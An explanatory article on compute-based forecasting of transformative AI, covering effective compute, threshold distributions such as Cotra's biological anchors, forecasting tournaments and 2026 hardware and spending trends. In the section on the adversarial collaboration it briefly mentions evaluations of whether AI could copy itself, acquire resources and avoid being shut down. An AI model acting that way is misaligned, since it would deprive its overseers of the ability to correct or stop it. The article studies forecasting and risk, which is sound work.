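# Why near-term AI observations constrain input trends more than the compute threshold for transformative AI

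## How a compute-based model turns trends into a date

Compute-based forecasting estimates when AI will reach a given level of capability. The forecaster projects how much computation developers will have for training a model, estimates how much a model that capable would need, and finds the year when the first amount overtakes the second. Most such forecasts concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, or a narrower milestone used as a proxy for it.

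In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, based on the number of operations a human brain performs each second. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes him as a pioneer of this method. Later forecasters used the computation needed to train an AI instead of the brain's speed, and added figures for spending and better algorithms. Forecasters can check those figures against past data, but they have no such data on how much computation transformative AI needs, because nobody has built it.

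### Effective compute and the threshold

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Forecasters count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to *Grokking bioanchors*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. One order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so growth of 1 OOM a year means tenfold growth a year. A run's training compute depends on how many dollars the developer spends on it and how many FLOP each dollar buys.

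Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took the same amount of training compute as the company's much older GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms, but forecasters usually count all of it as algorithmic progress.

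Effective compute combines the two kinds of growth in one number:

E(t) = A(t) × C(t)

Here C(t) is the training compute of the largest run in year t, and A(t) is the factor by which algorithms have become more efficient since a chosen base year. In a 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson gives the illustration that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. With 2020 as the base year, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2025 would then count as 10^27 FLOP of effective compute.

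A single factor A(t) is accurate only if better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale of training, and some evidence suggests they don't. Epoch AI cites an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If such gaps keep widening with scale, the right value of A(t) depends on the size of the training run, and figures for effective compute are less precise than the notation suggests.

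The threshold, θ, is the effective compute at which a model would reach the forecast milestone. Because θ is defined relative to the algorithms of the base year, it describes a hypothetical training run. In Davidson's version, θ is the amount of compute with which experts in 2020 could have trained the system, given two to five years to experiment with that compute and design a training run.

The choice of base year changes the size of θ but not the date. Suppose algorithms became ten times as efficient between 2020 and 2023. A threshold of 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms is then 10^35 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, and every value of E(t) drops by the same factor of ten. Comparing thresholds from two forecasts does require converting them to the same base year first.

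In the model, the milestone arrives when E(t) reaches θ. Epoch AI wrote this condition in a 2023 timeline model as A × I × F > T, where A is algorithmic efficiency, I is investment in the training run, F is FLOP per dollar and T is the requirement. Equivalently, we can measure compute in physical FLOP and let the requirement shrink as algorithms improve, which gives C(t) ≥ θ/A(t).

This rule treats enough compute as sufficient for transformative AI, which forecasters acknowledge is a strong simplification. Davidson notes that the framework does not separately model training data or the simulated environments used to train models, and that it ignores lags between developing a system and deploying it.

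### The arrival time

Suppose effective compute grows steadily by g OOM a year from a present level E₀. After t years it stands at

E(t) = E₀ × 10^(g·t)

or, in logarithms to base ten,

log E(t) = log E₀ + g·t

The milestone arrives at the time T at which E(T) = θ. Putting θ on the left-hand side and solving for T gives

T = (log θ − log E₀) / g

The numerator is a distance in orders of magnitude (OOMs), and the denominator is a speed in OOMs per year. Effective compute is the product of algorithmic efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent, so its growth in OOMs is the sum of theirs. For instance, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa assumes that algorithmic efficiency currently grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold. Effective compute therefore grows thirteenfold a year, or 0.70 + 0.41 = 1.11 OOMs.

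An example with round numbers shows the formula at work. The numbers are illustrative and belong to no published forecast. Let the largest training run today have an effective compute of E₀ = 10^27 FLOP, with today as the base year, and let effective compute grow by g = 1 OOM a year. The forecaster does not know θ and expresses the uncertainty as a bell curve over log₁₀ θ, with its centre at 32 and a standard deviation of 3. The central date is then (32 − 27)/1 = 5 years away. Other points on the curve give other dates:

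| log₁₀ θ | Place on the curve | Years until arrival | Probability of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | one standard deviation below the centre | 2 | 16% |
| 32 | centre | 5 | 50% |
| 35 | one standard deviation above the centre | 8 | 84% |

Almost 5% of this curve lies below 10^27, at thresholds that developers would already have crossed. In a real forecast, you would have to trim that part, but leaving it in keeps the arithmetic simple.

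Published models also treat the growth rates as uncertain, so they use simulation instead of a formula. In Epoch AI's procedure, which is typical, the computer repeatedly draws a threshold and a set of growth rates at random, runs the trends forward, and checks in each year whether effective compute exceeds the threshold. The share of runs in which it does so by 2040, for example, is the probability of transformative AI by 2040.

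Few forecasters expect growth to be steady. Spending on a single training run cannot outgrow the economy forever, which slows the growth of E(t), while AI that does part of the work of AI research would speed it up. The formula still holds if g is the average growth rate over the whole distance to the threshold.

Davidson uses a compute-based model to estimate how long AI would take to go from readily performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing all of them. His best guess is that this requires 4 orders of magnitude (OOM) more effective compute. Effective compute grows by about 0.7 OOM a year at first, then by about 0.4 once the largest training run can no longer take a larger share of the world's AI chips. The average is about 0.5 OOM a year, so the transition takes about eight years. In a fuller simulation, where AI gradually takes over more of the research, the estimate falls to five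 years.

### Five models and their milestones

Most of the later work builds on *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy. The report forecasts when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single model that, running in many copies, would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. On the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra described the cost of training such a model as a proxy for transformative AI in general. The report uses six comparisons with biology to estimate the threshold, which is the compute needed to train the model with 2020 algorithms. The lowest estimate starts from the computation one human brain performs between birth and age 32, and the highest from the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved.

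Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) uses a more demanding milestone of AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to rearrange their work around the AI and could do so within a year. Davidson took the distribution over the compute threshold from Cotra, with a median of 10^36 FLOP using 2020 algorithms, and modelled the speed of progress by adding an economic model of how investment and partial automation drive hardware, software and spending.

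The Direct Approach estimates the threshold from a scaling law rather than from the brain. The law is a formula that relates a language model's prediction error to its size and the amount of its training data. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) used it to calculate how much training a model would need before an expert could no longer reliably tell its output from human writing, even over a text as long as a scientific paper. They regard the answer as an upper bound, since a system can be very good at a task without resembling a human who does it. Epoch AI built its timeline model on this estimate. The model's milestone is transformative AI, and its threshold is the compute needed to reach it with 2023 algorithms.

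The AI Futures Project published its model in December 2025. The model's first major milestone is the Automated Coder, a coding AI that, using 5% of a leading AI company's compute, would do the company's coding without human engineers as fast as the engineers would without AI. Once its coding AI is better than this, the company would rather lose its engineers than the AI.

To find the threshold, the forecasters extrapolate time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. A model's time horizon is usually the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 50% of the time, but the forecasters use a stricter standard of 80%. They then have to guess which time horizon an Automated Coder would have. They think trends in time horizon are better evidence than comparisons with the brain, though Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the two people whose forecasts accompany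 the model, is "quite nervous about relying so much" on them.

Kwa's model, which METR published in February 2026, is a response to the AI Futures Model. It has 8 parameters instead of 33 and does not use time horizons. Its milestone is AI automating more than 99% of AI research and development. Kwa starts from a rough estimate that AI could already do between a quarter and a half of that work in January 2026. In the model, the automated share then rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and the threshold is the amount of effective compute at which the share passes 99%.

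Forecasts for these milestones can give different dates without contradicting each other. A company could have an Automated Coder well before any AI could do every cognitive task, so a forecaster could expect the first in 2030 and the second in 2045.

### Likelihood ratios

A forecaster uses the likelihood ratio to decide how each new observation about AI should change the estimates of g and θ. This ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another.

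Arbital's *Likelihood ratio*, an entry on a website that explains mathematics, uses a murder mystery as its example. Someone has killed Mr Boddy with a knife. There was a 25% chance that the killer would use a knife if it was Professor Plum, and a 5% chance if it was Mrs White. The likelihood ratio is therefore 25/5 = 5 in favour of Plum, and a detective updates by multiplying the prior odds by this ratio. A detective who thought the two suspects equally likely should now hold odds of five to one that Plum did it, a probability of about 83%.

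Now suppose the detective learns that the murder took place on a Tuesday, and that both suspects were in the house all week with no reason to prefer one day to another. A Tuesday is equally probable whether Plum or White did it, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. A hundred more facts that are equally probable under both hypotheses would also leave the odds unchanged, however accurate or surprising they were, because each one multiplies the odds by 1.

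The same holds for forecasts of AI. In the numerical example, suppose two forecasters agree that E₀ is 10^27 and g is 1, but one puts θ at 10^30, three years away, and the other at 10^34, seven years away. A year later, the largest training run reaches an effective compute of 10^28. Both forecasters expected this, because E₀ × 10^(g·t) doesn't depend on θ. The likelihood ratio between their thresholds is therefore 1, and neither forecaster has a reason to move towards the other's threshold.

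A third forecaster, who thought g was 0.5, had expected 10^27.5. If measurements of effective compute have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2 OOM, the observation is about 23 times as probable under g = 1 as under g = 0.5. One year of data therefore nearly resolves the disagreement about the growth rate but provides no evidence about the threshold.

The ratio between the thresholds is exactly 1 only while growth does not depend on θ. In Davidson's model, growth depends on θ to some extent, because AI takes over more of the research as effective compute approaches the threshold, which speeds up the research. A lower threshold would therefore make the trends accelerate earlier. But while AI contributes little to its own development, two quite different thresholds imply nearly the same growth, so evidence to distinguish them has to come from what models can do at a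 given level of effective compute.

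## Why forecasts that share the same trends give different dates

A forecaster who uses the arrival formula can be wrong about the threshold θ or the growth rate g. If the threshold is one OOM higher than the forecaster thought, the milestone comes 1/g years later, whether it was near or far. If growth is slower than the forecaster thought, every remaining OOM takes longer, so the delay grows with the distance to the threshold.

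### How much each uncertainty spreads the date

Let D be the distance to the threshold, log θ − log E₀, so that T = D/g. Small errors Δθ in log θ and Δg in the growth rate shift the date by

ΔT ≈ Δθ/g − D·Δg/g²

The minus sign is there because faster growth brings the date forward. Squaring this expression and averaging over the forecaster's uncertainty gives the variance of the date. If the two errors are independent, the term containing their product averages to zero, which leaves

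σ_T² ≈ (σ_θ/g)² + (D·σ_g/g²)²

Here σ_θ is the standard deviation of log₁₀ θ in OOMs, σ_g is the standard deviation of the growth rate in OOMs a year, and σ_T is the resulting standard deviation of the date in years.

The example above had D = 5, g = 1 and σ_θ = 3. Suppose the forecaster also knows the growth rate to within σ_g = 0.15. The threshold then contributes 3/1 = 3 years of spread and growth contributes 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 years. The variance is 9 + 0.56 = 9.56, of which the threshold accounts for about 94%. Learning the exact growth rate would only reduce σ_T from 3.1 years to 3.0.

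With σ_g = 0.4, growth contributes a standard deviation of 2 years, the total variance is 9 + 4 = 13, and the threshold's share falls to about 69%. Whether dates differ mainly because thresholds differ therefore depends on how well forecasters know growth, and past growth forecasts have sometimes been far off.

Uncertainty about growth matters more when the threshold is farther away. The threshold contributes more to the uncertainty in the date whenever σ_θ is larger than D × (σ_g/g), the distance multiplied by the relative uncertainty in growth. If σ_θ is 3 OOM, growth has to be uncertain by 60% to matter as much as the threshold at a distance of 5 OOM, but only by 20% at 15 OOM. Forecasters in 2020 thought they were a long way from the threshold, so errors about growth could shift their dates more than the same errors would today.

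The formula is a first-order approximation and works poorly when growth is very uncertain. With σ_g = 0.4, growth one standard deviation above the centre gives an arrival in 3.6 years, and one standard deviation below gives 8.3 years, so the distribution has a longer tail on the late side. The formula also assumes that the threshold and growth are independent. This fails in models like Davidson's, where a lower threshold brings faster growth, so arrival dates vary more than the formula implies.

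### How wide the threshold distributions are

Published estimates of the threshold are uncertain by at least the 3 OOM in the example. Cotra's 2020 report has the widest distribution of the well-known estimates because of how it calculates the threshold.

Cotra's lifetime anchor assumes that the human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. Over the 32 years (about 10^9 seconds) it counts as growing up, that comes to about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this to a median of about 10^28 FLOP because machines that people design tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. She gave the anchor a weight of only 5%. If it were right, developers in 2020 would already have been able to train a transformative model or would have been very close, yet neural networks then had few major economic uses.

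Cotra gave 65% of the weight to three neural network anchors, which assume that running a transformative model would take about as much computation as a brain performs. She estimated that this would be 10^16 FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms. A model of that size might have 3 × 10^14 parameters and, based on scaling laws fitted to existing models, might need about 10^13 data points for training.

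The difficulty is deciding what counts as a data point, because tasks differ in how long feedback takes. A model predicting the next word of a text gets feedback almost immediately, while one doing scientific research might have to work for years before getting any on its approach. Cotra called this delay the effective horizon. A horizon of H seconds of the model's experience implies about H × 10^30 FLOP of training compute. She considered horizons from one second to 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, so the choice of horizon alone can move the compute threshold by nine orders of magnitude.

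The evolution anchor is the highest. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022) quotes the calculation: about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time, each with roughly the brain activity of a nematode worm, for a total of 10^25 FLOP per second. Over a billion years, or about 10^16 seconds, that makes 10^41 FLOP.

| Anchor | Training compute with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
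|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | about 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^30 to 10^33 | 20% |
| Genome | slightly above the short-horizon estimate | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 10^33 to 10^36 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^36 to 10^39 | 15% |
| Evolution | about 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | – | 10% |

The genome anchor assumes a model with only as many parameters as the human genome has units of information, trained over long horizons.

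Each anchor also has its own spread, and the combined distribution gives non-negligible probability to thresholds from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. In Cotra's model, effective compute grows by about 0.4 OOM a year on average, so crossing that range would take about 65 years.

Critics have disputed individual anchors by almost as much. For example, rerunning evolution might require simulating the environment as well as the brains. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists Ege Erdil's estimate of 10^45 FLOP for this, based on a thermodynamic argument, and another estimate of 10^60 FLOP for a molecular simulation of the whole Earth. Marius Hobbhahn thought the evolution anchor deserved a weight of 3% because evolution is such an inefficient search method, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to discard biological anchors altogether.

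Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the Direct Approach, has a narrower distribution. In 2023 he centred it on 10^32 FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about 3 OOMs. He started from the Direct Approach's estimate, which he regards as an upper bound, and lowered it by a few OOMs.

To compare this with Cotra's distribution, we need a common base year. Epoch AI estimated in December 2022 that algorithmic progress had been halving compute requirements about every nine months. At that rate, 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms is a little over 10^33 with 2020 algorithms, between two and three orders of magnitude below the median of 10^36 that Davidson used.

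A critic of Barnett's forecast argued for an even lower threshold. GPT-4 had taken about 10^25 FLOP and GPT-3 about a hundredth of that, and the critic thought two more jumps of the same size, to 10^29 FLOP, were a reasonable guess for transformative AI. Barnett replied that the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was more like three orders of magnitude once better algorithms were included. This put his own threshold of 10^32 FLOP only 2.3 jumps beyond GPT-4, which matched his intuition. Both used the same two models and the same trend, but they disagreed about how many more such jumps transformative AI would take, and neither could point to a measurement that would settle it.

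Some differences in dates don't come from θ or g. Barnett expected transformative AI within about 15 years if nothing delayed it, but his overall median was 20 to 30 years because he also allowed for regulation, other delays and mistakes in the model. A reader pointed out that Davidson's model, run with a median threshold of 10^31 FLOP, gave a 28% chance of full automation before 2030, whereas Barnett had given transformative AI only a 2% chance by then. Barnett attributed most of the gap to delays that Davidson's model leaves out, but he also conceded that 2% was too low and later raised it to 18%.

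### The objection to Cotra's fixed growth rates

In Cotra's report, nearly all the uncertainty in the date comes from the threshold, partly because of how she built the model, as Barnett pointed out in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. Cotra entered the threshold as a probability distribution and the trends in hardware prices, algorithms and spending as single numbers. Single numbers can't add any variance to the date, so we can't cite the model's output as evidence that the trends matter less than the threshold.

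Cotra thought the trends were uncertain. Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* collects Cotra's remarks about them. Cotra called her hardware estimates "unusually unstable" and thought a conversation with a hardware expert could easily change her mind. She had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. When she varied her assumptions, plausible median dates ranged from 2040 to 2080.

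The variance formula roughly estimates what the fixed numbers leave out. The largest published training run in 2020 had used about 10^23 FLOP, so a median threshold of 10^36 was 13 OOM away. If we treat the range from 10^24 to 10^50 as four standard deviations, σ_θ is 6.5 OOM. Uncertainty of 30% in the growth rate would have accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the date, and 50% for half.

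Barnett concluded that Cotra's distribution should be wider and later. He thought hardware prices would keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly, instead of every 2.5 years as Cotra assumed, and he gave about an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic. One reader replied that widening the distribution should also raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030, because extra uncertainty adds probability to early dates as well as late ones. Widening does have that effect, but slower hardware progress would lower the probability.

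Later events have made the objection look stronger. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the anchors, which readers had found the strangest part of the model, held up well, and it looks for the error elsewhere. Its verdict on the anchors rests partly on how far AI "subjectively feels like it still has to go", so it is hardly a measurement of θ. Still, a forecaster who had treated the trends as settled and studied only the threshold would have missed the error.

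### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

If people who forecast early and late dates for transformative AI expect the same trends, their forecasts of the inputs should be similar. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, allows a direct check. Its 169 forecasters were 80 superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, and 89 experts on various threats to humanity.

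Three of the tournament's questions came close to the inputs of Cotra's model. They asked about the price of computing, the amount spent on the largest AI experiment, and how efficiently developers could train an image classifier. About 31 superforecasters answered each one. Hadshar converted their median answers into Cotra's terms:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
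| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

These forecasters did not share Cotra's trends. Her figures for prices and spending imply roughly five orders of magnitude more physical compute for the largest training run in 2050 than theirs do. The gap was already about two orders of magnitude in the mid-2020s.

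Some of the gap comes from the wording of the questions. The tournament asked for retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get. Image classification is also a narrow task, and progress on it may be easier than on AI in general, which probably explains why the superforecasters look more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms. Cotra expected the most expensive training run to be an unreleased one, perhaps two to eight times as costly as any published run. The tournament's question also covered unreleased models, but the forecasters did not mention them. None of this explains the difference in predicted spending growth, which had the largest effect on the results.

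Hadshar then ran the superforecasters' inputs through Cotra's model, keeping Cotra's threshold distribution because the tournament had not asked about one. The model gave a 20% chance that a developer could afford enough compute for transformative AI by 2050, 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. With Cotra's own inputs, it had given 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. This forty-year difference is the clearest example of forecasts disagreeing about dates while using the same distribution for θ.

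The superforecasters' own dates were even later than those the model produced from their inputs. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, about a tenth of the model's figure. For 2100, replacing Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' lowers the model's probability from 78% to 60%, but their own direct forecast was 3%. Most of the difference between their forecast and Cotra's therefore remains after accounting for their different views of the trends.

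A higher threshold may not explain all of that difference. The survey defined transformative AI by its economic effect, a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%, and a model could be affordable long before it had that effect. With a definition based on cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, the superforecasters gave 13% by 2070. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that, on another question, they gave an even chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. Judging by their comments during the tournament, they probably also rejected some of the model's assumptions.

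Their direct answers weren't very consistent, either. About 26% of the superforecasters gave at least a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. Using a model at least makes a forecaster's beliefs about trends and dates consistent with each other, though it doesn't show whether they are true.

A second analysis, *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, repeated the exercise with Epoch AI's Direct Approach model. The superforecasters' inputs gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, compared with 35% in Cotra's model. The two models differ mainly in how they estimate the threshold, and that difference probably explains most of the 18-point gap. The experts' inputs gave 65%, compared with a direct forecast of 16%.

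Nobody could have used three years of scores from the tournament to decide whether to trust superforecasters or experts about the rest of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the two groups did about equally well overall. A follow-up, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reported no correlation between a person's short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. Similar scores don't prove that the two groups expected the same things, since they could have made different mistakes, and the tournament covered pandemics, climate change and nuclear war as well as AI.

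### Looking for questions that would settle the matter by 2030

The institute followed the tournament with a project designed to find informative near-term questions. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 domain experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). The two groups disagreed about the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. At the start, the median was 25% in the concerned group and 0.1% among the sceptics.

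For eight weeks the participants read, argued and proposed questions, most of which would resolve by 2030. They estimated how much each possible answer would change their minds. The researchers could then average over a question's possible answers, weighted by how likely the participants thought each one, to calculate how much the question would be expected to narrow the gap.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. Questions about progress in many AI capabilities and about AI's near-term economic effects, the two topics people discuss most, did not look strong.

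In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, explained part of the reason. The sceptics gave only about a 1% chance to such a finding, which would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, a likelihood ratio of about ten. A question like this can be very informative if the unlikely answer occurs, but its expected effect is small because the participants mostly expect the uninformative answer.

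The groups still disagreed after weeks of discussion, with the concerned group ending at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4's release.

This study was about catastrophe, so its 5% does not estimate how far near-term evidence would narrow a disagreement about dates. Two people could agree on when transformative AI will arrive but disagree about whether it will be dangerous. Both groups thought powerful AI, defined as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, was very likely to exist by 2100. The median probability was 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group.

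However, the participants also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues found the groups much closer on whether AI would cause some severe harm over the next thousand years, with medians of 40% and 30%. A good part of their disagreement was therefore about timing, and the questions they could think of for 2030 did little to resolve it.

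### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

By late 2026, forecasters with different dates had much less time left before their predictions diverged. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, together with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate AI research in 2027.

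Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed on more than Patel had expected. Both thought there was a substantial chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Neither regarded this as a huge difference, and both thought that even a 20% chance justified serious planning now.

They agreed less about 2027 itself. According to Patel, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence that year. Erdil expected AI that could beat any video game on Steam, the online games store, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. These are large advances, but far short of superintelligence.

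Erdil traced the disagreement to the "software-only singularity", the idea that better AI could keep improving its own algorithms with a fixed supply of computing hardware. Each improvement would speed up the next for many OOMs before the process ran out. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to give this a high probability. In terms of the arrival formula, the two disagreed more about how fast g will rise once AI does the research than about θ or the current trends. A forecaster can't infer either that future growth rate or the threshold from past data on spending and chips.

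The next two years will provide some evidence about which forecast is better, though less if no intelligence explosion occurs. Erdil gives a probability of about 80% that none will have occurred by the start of 2029, while Kokotajlo gives less than 50%. If none has occurred by then, the likelihood ratio will be at least 1.6 in Erdil's favour. If one has, it will be at least 2.5 in Kokotajlo's.

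## What spending and hardware data reveal about the growth of compute

AI companies now rarely publish how much compute they used to train a model, but outsiders can estimate compute from the companies' chip purchases, data centre rentals and the spending they report to investors. Forecasters therefore know the growth of physical compute better than any other quantity in the arrival formula.

### Estimating the compute of one training run

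Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, describes two main methods. The first starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of FLOP per second that a chip can perform according to its specifications. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the run actually achieves. It is typically 30% to 50% in large runs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. OpenAI disclosed, for example, that one version of its image model ImageGPT took about 2,500 days of work on V100 chips. A V100 has a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a day has 86,400 seconds, so at 30% utilisation the run took

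2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

The second method counts the operations from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data, measured for language models in tokens, or word fragments. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and the training program does about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. For some newer models, which use only part of their network for each token, N counts only the parameters in use. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the data, because utilisation is often a guess.

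The error in an estimate of training compute depends on what the developer has disclosed. For the best-documented models, Epoch AI is 90% confident that the true figure is within a factor of 3 of its estimate. For others the factor is 10, and for the least documented it is 31. GPT-4 is in the last group because its estimate relies on second-hand reports about its training.

When even such reports are missing, researchers sometimes infer a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute they know. Anyone studying how capability depends on compute has to leave these estimates out, because they were calculated from capability and would fit the assumed relation even if it were wrong.

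### Fitting a growth rate

To find the growth rate, researchers plot the logarithm of training compute against release date and fit a straight line. The slope is the growth in OOMs a year. Suppose that n models a year appear at even intervals over L years, and that they scatter around the line with a standard deviation of s OOM. The standard error of the slope is then approximately

√12 × s / (√n × L^1.5)

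A longer period reduces the standard error because it includes more models and spreads them over more time, so an error in any one of them tilts the line less. With s = 0.5 and five models a year, the standard error is 0.27 OOM per year with two years of data, 0.07 with five and 0.02 with ten.

In 2024, Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Using only models released since February 2022, it found 4.4-fold annual growth, with an interval of 1.5 to 11.8. Measured in orders of magnitude, the second interval is more than nine times as wide as the first.

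These intervals don't account for the choice of which models to count, which can matter more than the scatter. Compute for models among the ten largest at their release grew 5.3-fold a year over the whole period but 4.2-fold a year after a slowdown around 2018. The second figure falls to 3.3 if the sample includes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their compute for simulated games. Compute for language models grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017, but much of that growth came from catching up with larger models in other fields. After language models caught up around 2020, compute for the largest ones grew about fivefold a year.

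From the data available in mid-2020, a forecaster could therefore have chosen an annual growth rate of 3.2-fold, for notable models, or 6.9-fold, for the largest ones. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at these rates gives a largest training run of between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is inside that range. This is a weak test because the GPT-4 estimate could be wrong by a factor of 31, but other large models of the time also lie close to the trend.

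### Spending, prices and chips in 2026

The latest growth rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which it updated in November, and from its more detailed studies:

| Quantity | Growth per year | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 0.70 |
| Cost of training | 3.5-fold | 0.54 |
| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 0.17 |
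| Length of frontier training runs, since 2020 | 1.4-fold | 0.15 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 0.40 |
| Computing power of all AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 0.52 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold | 0.52 |

The growth rates in the first three rows are consistent. If each year developers spend 3.5 times as much and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation, training compute should grow 5.2-fold a year, close to the 5-fold growth in the first row. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 for that row. The largest training run it knew of as of mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The trend is less certain after early 2025 because researchers have little data on closed models released since then.

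A short record of price-performance can be misleading. Epoch AI measured price-performance by dividing the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount buyers paid for them. It grew by only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster with only the first 18 months of data would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped. The fit over all three years gives growth of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

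If compute per dollar grows 49% a year, the price of compute halves every 1.7 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5 and the superforecasters' 4.1. Three years of data with one unusually large jump are too little to establish a new long-run rate, and the historical average is closer to 30% a year, almost exactly what Cotra assumed. Still, those who thought Cotra was too optimistic about hardware have been wrong so far.

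Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. Analysts use the H100, an Nvidia chip, as a unit for comparing chips. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024. That is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown were not statistically significant and may reflect only a dip in sales before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

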